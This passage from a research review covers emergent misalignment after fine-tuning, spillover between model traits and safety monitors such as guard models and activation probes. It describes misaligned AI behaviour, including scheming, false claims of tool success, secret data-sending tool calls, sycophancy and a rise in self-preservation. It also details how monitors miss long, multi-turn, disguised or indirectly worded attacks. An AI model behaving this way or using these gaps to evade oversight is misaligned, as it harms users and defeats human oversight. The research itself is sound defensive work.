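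All three worked on standard tests, but misalignment returned when the test prompts shared features with the training data. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers after training on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations.

| Share of insecure code in training | Standard questions | Questions in a format like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
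| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |

The models had thus learned to misbehave in response to an accidental cue, the format, and their misbehaviour extended well beyond insecure code. Later fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 good conversations did not remove the effect. After inoculation prompting, even harmless instructions that resembled the training instruction in form could bring the behaviour back.

Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes. But Dubiński and colleagues found a significant amount of it in GPT-4.1 when the test prompts contained cues from that training. An acceptable reason for the code may therefore limit where the misalignment appears without preventing it.

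The three repairs are still useful because they often removed misalignment on ordinary prompts and lowered its rate on prompts with cues. Inoculation prompting left less misalignment when the model learned from its own responses or from examples with written reasoning. Developers who use these repairs need to test with prompts that resemble the suspect training data as well as with general questions.

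### How one trait affects others

Emergent misalignment surprised the researchers who discovered it. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tried to find out whether such side effects are predictable. They studied 24 traits, some desirable, such as cooperation, and some worrying, such as power-seeking. They raised one trait at a time and measured what happened to the other 23, using four methods:

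- a system prompt that asked for the trait
- eight examples of the trait in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples
- reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait

The models were Qwen3.5 9B, the pretrained version of the same model, and Nemotron 3 Super 120B. Only Qwen3.5 9B received all four methods. A language model scored each response for the trait in question, and the researchers defined the spillover from trait A to trait B as

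S(A → B) = score for B after raising A − score for B before

They converted the scores to a log-odds scale, so that changes near 0 or 100 would count fully, and divided by each trait's standard deviation. On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as much as the target, in either direction. Stronger effects on the target usually came with more spillover.

The table shows how well different sources of information predicted the spillover from supervised fine-tuning.

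| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation with actual spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking for the same trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data with no target trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
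| The model's own forecasts | 0.24 |
| The effect of trait B on trait A | 0.18 |

Experiments predicted spillover better than reasoning did. A developer could learn something by first training another model on the dataset or, with less effort, by asking for the trait in a system prompt. However, the figure of 0.71 may be partly due to all three models learning from the same examples. An example written to show one trait also contains hints of others, and Hunter and colleagues could not separate the effect of those hints from how the models generalise.

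Much of the spillover had little to do with the target trait. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5 9B for almost any trait tended to make it more like its pretrained version. The average change in each trait correlated at 0.88 with the difference between Qwen3.5 9B and its pretrained version. The changes included refusing fewer harmful requests and showing less concern for the user. Fine-tuning on a harmless subject may therefore partly undo earlier safety training.

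Some effects of desirable traits were hard to foresee. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 units and punitiveness by 0.62, and it made the models less agreeable. From human psychology, one would expect the opposite in each case. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10 units. These figures are averages over the three models, and each of these increases occurred in all three.

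The researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so the individual figures are uncertain. Some pairs of traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, also overlap in meaning, so some spillover is unsurprising. A second language model scored a sample of responses very similarly, but people checked only a few. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, which is sensible because the available forecasts performed poorly.

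### Spreading a skill without its side effects

Selective generalisation means training a model so that a wanted behaviour spreads and an unwanted one does not. In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to do this when developers have only a small set of examples of good behaviour.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small Gemma model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples, the user proposed a correct answer and the assistant confirmed it, so the data never showed the assistant disagreeing. The model improved at this task and at related arithmetic, but it also became more likely to confirm wrong answers. The effect was strongest in mathematics and weaker for capital cities and medical advice. The researchers counted only questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly, so ignorance does not explain the errors.

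In the other experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3 8B to give bad medical advice and tried to stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects. The medical advice stood in for any behaviour that is useful in one setting and harmful elsewhere. They had about 300 examples of good behaviour to work with.

Across the methods, better-aligned models generally learned less from the task. Mixing the good examples into the training data taught the model those examples but did not make it well behaved more broadly. Giving them enough weight to prevent misalignment made the model worse at the task. The good examples also helped mainly with subjects close to their own. For instance, only examples about common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that subject.

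The most successful method penalised KL divergence from the original model, as reinforcement learning from human preferences does, but applied the penalty only on the good examples. A stronger penalty preserves more of the original behaviour but limits how much the model can learn.

However, when Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared this penalty with three other existing methods across nine experiments in *Inoculation Adapters*, it did worst overall. They argue that an experiment like the one on medical advice favours any method that limits generalisation, because the behaviour to be learned is narrow. In their own experiments, the wanted behaviour also had to spread. For example, they trained one model on reckless sports advice written in French, and wanted it to answer in French on every subject without becoming misaligned. They also used neutral conversations for the penalty instead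 of examples chosen for good behaviour, which may explain some of the difference in results.

Riché and colleagues propose a method based on adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to a model. Developers first train one adapter to produce the unwanted behaviour, then keep it attached and unchanged while they train a second adapter on the task. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted behaviour, training pushes the second one less towards learning it. The developers then discard the first adapter and keep the second.

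On average, the three versions of this method balanced wanted and unwanted behaviour better than existing methods, but the margins of error were too wide to establish by how much. The simplest version suppressed unwanted behaviour most strongly and left fewer accidental triggers than inoculation prompting, but taught less of the wanted behaviour. The version that taught the most left considerably more triggers.

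## Can a separate monitor catch what safety training misses?

Safety training can remove unwanted behaviour on ordinary prompts but leave it in place on unusual ones, so developers also run monitors alongside their models. A monitor reads a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags unsafe behaviour. The developer can then block the response or pass the conversation to a person or a more expensive system for review.

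One common kind of monitor is a guard model, a language model that developers fine-tune to label conversations as safe or unsafe. It learns from a limited set of examples, so it can fail on unfamiliar inputs just as the model it monitors can. If every tool call in its training data succeeded and was labelled safe, the guard model may treat all tool calls as safe. It could then miss a conversation in which a playlist tool returns an error and the assistant tells the user that the playlist is ready.

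### Testing monitors on failures they have not seen

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), a benchmark of alignment failures outside the training distribution. Existing guard models are hard to test on unfamiliar failures because their developers trained them on very large safety datasets, so few kinds of failure are certain to be new to them. Any new failure that researchers found would probably enter the training data of the next generation of guard models.

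Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on about 85,000 labelled conversations that left out seven kinds of failure:

- jailbreaks
- false claims about tools, such as reporting success after an error
- hidden tool calls, such as secretly sending a user's data to someone else
- insecure code
- scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning shows awareness of a test and a plan to cause harm
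- extreme sycophancy, in which the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully
- controlling responses, in which the assistant tries to direct the user's actions

The first four failures involve unfamiliar prompts, while the last three pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar responses. An automated check of training data samples usually flagged under 1% of conversations as containing these failures, and most of those flags were wrong. The failures are out-of-distribution only relative to the monitors' safety training, since the underlying models' pretraining data may well include descriptions of all seven.

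Each monitor gives a conversation x a score S(x), and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold t. The researchers set t so that the monitor flags 1% of safe conversations of a familiar kind, then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations it flags:

P( S(x) > t | x is safe and familiar ) = 0.01

recall = P( S(x) > t | x is unsafe )

Fixing the false-alarm rate makes the comparison fair, because any monitor can raise its recall by flagging more of everything.

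### Looking unsafe and looking unfamiliar

A guard model estimates whether a conversation is unsafe. Feng and colleagues combined one with detectors that estimate whether the conversation differs from the training data. Their reasoning is that an unfamiliar conversation deserves suspicion even if the guard model does not flag it.

One detector uses perplexity, which reflects how surprising a text's tokens are to a model on average. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to predict the safe training conversations and measured its perplexity on new ones. If the model gives every token in a 100-token conversation a probability of 1 in 5, the perplexity is 5. If five of those tokens instead have a probability of 1 in 1,000, perplexity rises only to 6.5. If 50 of them have a probability of 1 in 50, it rises to 15.8. The detector can therefore miss a short but very strange passage in a long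 conversation.

The other detector uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a group, relative to how much the group varies. Let h be the guard model's internal activity at the end of a conversation, μ the average activity over the safe training conversations, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how features vary together. Then

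distance = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

For example, if two uncorrelated features both average 0 and have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a conversation at (3, 0) has a distance of √(3²/1²) = 3. A conversation at (0, 10) has a distance of only √(10²/10²) = 1, because the second feature often varies that much.

The combined score is a weighted sum:

S(x) = guard score + λ · unfamiliarity score

With λ = 0.1 and a threshold of 9, a conversation with a guard score of 1 and a distance of 60 scores 7 and passes. If its distance were 90, it would score 10 and set off an alarm. The researchers chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so they did not tune it on the seven held-out failures.

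### How much the detectors add

The table shows recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B.

| Unsafe conversations | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
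| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling responses | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Together, the two detectors raised average recall across familiar and unfamiliar failures from about 39% to just over 45%. On the seven unfamiliar kinds, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%, so even the best monitor missed about six in ten of those failures. The gain also depends on how many false alarms a developer will accept. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the detectors raised average recall from 33.7% to at most 36.0%.

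Perplexity helped detect sycophancy, where flattery makes many words surprising, but not lies about tools, which affect only a few words. Mahalanobis distance did better on tool and code conversations because the guard model's internal activity on them was further from the familiar pattern, but recall on them was still below 9%.

A monitor that looks for unusual activity inside a network can also miss inputs that differ from the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. The method did barely better than chance because the classifier had not needed to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats. A guard model may likewise fail to represent the features that make a new failure unusual. In MOOD,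 sycophantic and controlling conversations produced internal activity much like that of familiar ones.

Larger monitors usually did better. In the Qwen2.5 family, the guard model's average recall was 29.3% with 1.5 billion parameters, 32.0% with 7 billion and 36.0% with 32 billion. Adding both detectors raised these figures to 36.7%, 38.8% and 43.5%. The smallest model with detectors had slightly higher recall than the largest without them, which is about 20 times its size, although the perplexity detector requires running a second small model.

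The Gemma results do not support so strong a conclusion. The 2-billion-parameter version with both detectors reached 34.8% recall, below the 40.4% of the 27-billion-parameter guard model alone. Adding both detectors to the 27-billion-parameter model raised its recall only to 40.8%, less than the 9-billion-parameter version achieved. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit the largest Gemma model.

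A Gemma 2 9B guard model was trained on six of the seven failures and tested on the seventh, to see whether more varied training data could make the detectors unnecessary. Recall on scheming rose from 37.1% to 81.6%, but recall on insecure code rose only from zero to 1.9%.

Some of these gains could come from similarities between the failures, so the researchers also trained separate guard models, each on one extra kind of failure. They counted a conversation as caught if any of these models flagged it. The group caught fewer cases of scheming than the single model with varied training (58.4%), but more jailbreaks (68.6% compared with 61.2%). The comparison favours the group, since six monitors with a false-alarm rate of 1% each can have a combined rate of up to 6%. Variety helps with some failures, but a developer can't count on it to help with a new one.

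### Activation probes for Gemini

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activity a model has already computed for a prompt, so it adds very little cost. In its simplest form, a probe learns a set of weights w and averages a score over the n tokens of the prompt:

score = (1/n) · Σ w · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the internal activity at token j.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the roughly 3,200 training prompts were short, and only 41 were attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. The researchers then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, on longer conversations and on disguised requests. For comparison, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the same prompts.

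| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
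| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

A simple probe averages its scores across all tokens, so a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. If 100 tokens score 10 and the other 999,900 score −1, the average is almost −1. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but this was not enough. The rolling-window probe instead calculates a weighted average for every run of 10 tokens and takes the highest, so a harmful passage counts as much in a long prompt as in a short one.

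Taking the highest score also gives a long harmless prompt more chances to be flagged by mistake. One design that used the highest-scoring individual tokens caught every long attack but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The rolling-window probe avoided most of this problem. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well, but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

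The new design helped less with other shifts, still missing about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and more than two-fifths of the disguised ones. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs varied training data as well as a better design, and that their methods do not significantly hinder attackers who adapt to the defence.

A cheap probe can also classify the clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a more expensive language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, this combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

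### Do monitors miss the same requests as the model?

A monitor adds little by flagging requests that the model would refuse anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured this with 647 harmful requests, each written in three versions that differed only in how openly they stated the aim. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the 647 requests in their most explicit version and 340 in their least explicit.

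Karne then tested seven monitors, four that read text and three that read internal activity, each with a false-alarm rate of 1% on ordinary chats. On the least explicit versions, the monitors flagged requests the model refused more often than those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The best monitor caught 55% of the answered requests and the worst caught 4%.

Combining monitors barely helped because they missed many of the same requests. The model refused 344 requests in their most explicit form but answered them in a less explicit one. The best single monitor missed 153 of these. All seven together missed 184 when their combined false-alarm rate was limited to 1%, and the best pair missed 133.

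The overlap seems to come from treating explicit wording as a sign of harm. Karne calculated the average change in a guard model's internal activity between the least and most explicit versions, then added that change to the model's activity while it read requests that Gemma had answered. The guard model flagged 100% of these requests, up from 26%, although the text had not changed. Adding the average change calculated from harmless requests instead raised the share to 96%. The experiment used only one guard model.

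Probes can also depend on the model's own decision to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 ways of reading internal activity in 15 models. On familiar prompts, these methods almost always scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a harmless one. On reworded prompts, Latent Guard, a probe from earlier research, did so only 62% of the time. Training it on 20 times as much data raised this to 65%, compared with 75% for a simple word-frequency classifier.

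The researchers next set each probe to the same false-alarm rate as the model's refusals. The model refused 32% of the reworded harmful prompts. Latent Guard caught 23% when it read the end of the request and 44% when it read the last point before the reply. However, its score there closely tracked whether the model refused. Such a probe can detect that a model nearly refused, but it is unlikely to catch a harmful request that the model was not close to refusing.

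### The cost of false alarms

Most conversations are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If q is the share of conversations that are unsafe, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

precision = qR / ( qR + (1 − q)F )

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations is unsafe, and that a monitor has a recall of 45% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 conversations, it flags 45 of the 100 unsafe ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are correct.

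Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, shows how a balanced test can hide this problem. The study, which a software company commissioned, used machine-written messages to test a commercial service that screens for fraud and abuse. In the English test of social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access), about half of the messages were harmful and 95.7% of the alarms were correct. By the study's cautious estimate, the share of correct alarms could fall to 49.9% if 10% of messages were harmful, and to 8.3% if 1% were.

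False alarms also affect some users more than others. When Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds, they gave a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times the weight of a missed attack, but gave one on a harmless cybersecurity question less than half that weight. The rolling-window probe accordingly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts and 6.7% of short, harmless security questions that resembled attacks, which would mostly affect students and security professionals.

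*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found a sharper conflict between blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones when it matched the two by topic. Its main probes blocked most of the harmless requests, while other versions blocked fewer but missed many harmful ones. A low false-alarm rate on one standard test did not carry over to these requests.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to limit false alarms. Anthropic continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can serve research or cause harm.

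Detectors of unfamiliar inputs also penalise people for being unusual. Feng and colleagues tested this with 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them on its own, 10.9% when combined with perplexity, and 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance. A developer who used the Mahalanobis combination to block responses would have made the model almost unusable in Swahili.

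The researchers reply that developers can check harmless cases and then add them to the training data. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's data cut false alarms to 7.6% without reducing average recall. This is a large improvement for little work, but Swahili speakers would still face more than seven times the false-alarm rate of users with familiar conversations. Someone also has to notice each affected group, probably after the monitor has flagged its members. MOOD contains no unsafe Swahili conversations, so the experiment does not show whether the adjusted detector would still catch them.

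Karne's attempts to retrain a guard model show that the choice of harmless examples matters. Training on harmful requests at all three levels of explicitness raised recall from 24% to 98% on the least explicit requests that Gemma answered, but the guard model then flagged 16.1% of harmless requests with similarly indirect wording. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels cut this to 1.1%, while recall fell to 89%. The guard model still flagged 9.4% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, compared with 0.4% before any retraining.

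Poorly matched examples made the guard model miss harmful requests that were worded indirectly. In another version, Karne trained it on harmful requests in their original wording, ordinary chats, and 1,350 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Recall on the least explicit requests fell to 3.5%, apparently because the guard model had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety. Adding harmless cases can therefore answer the objection for groups that developers know about, if the harmful examples cover the same styles and languages.

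The objection is also weaker when an alarm triggers a second check instead of a block. An unusual but legitimate user might then wait slightly longer for an answer, and the developer would pay for the extra check. The second check helps only if its monitor can correctly interpret the input that the first monitor flagged as unfamiliar.
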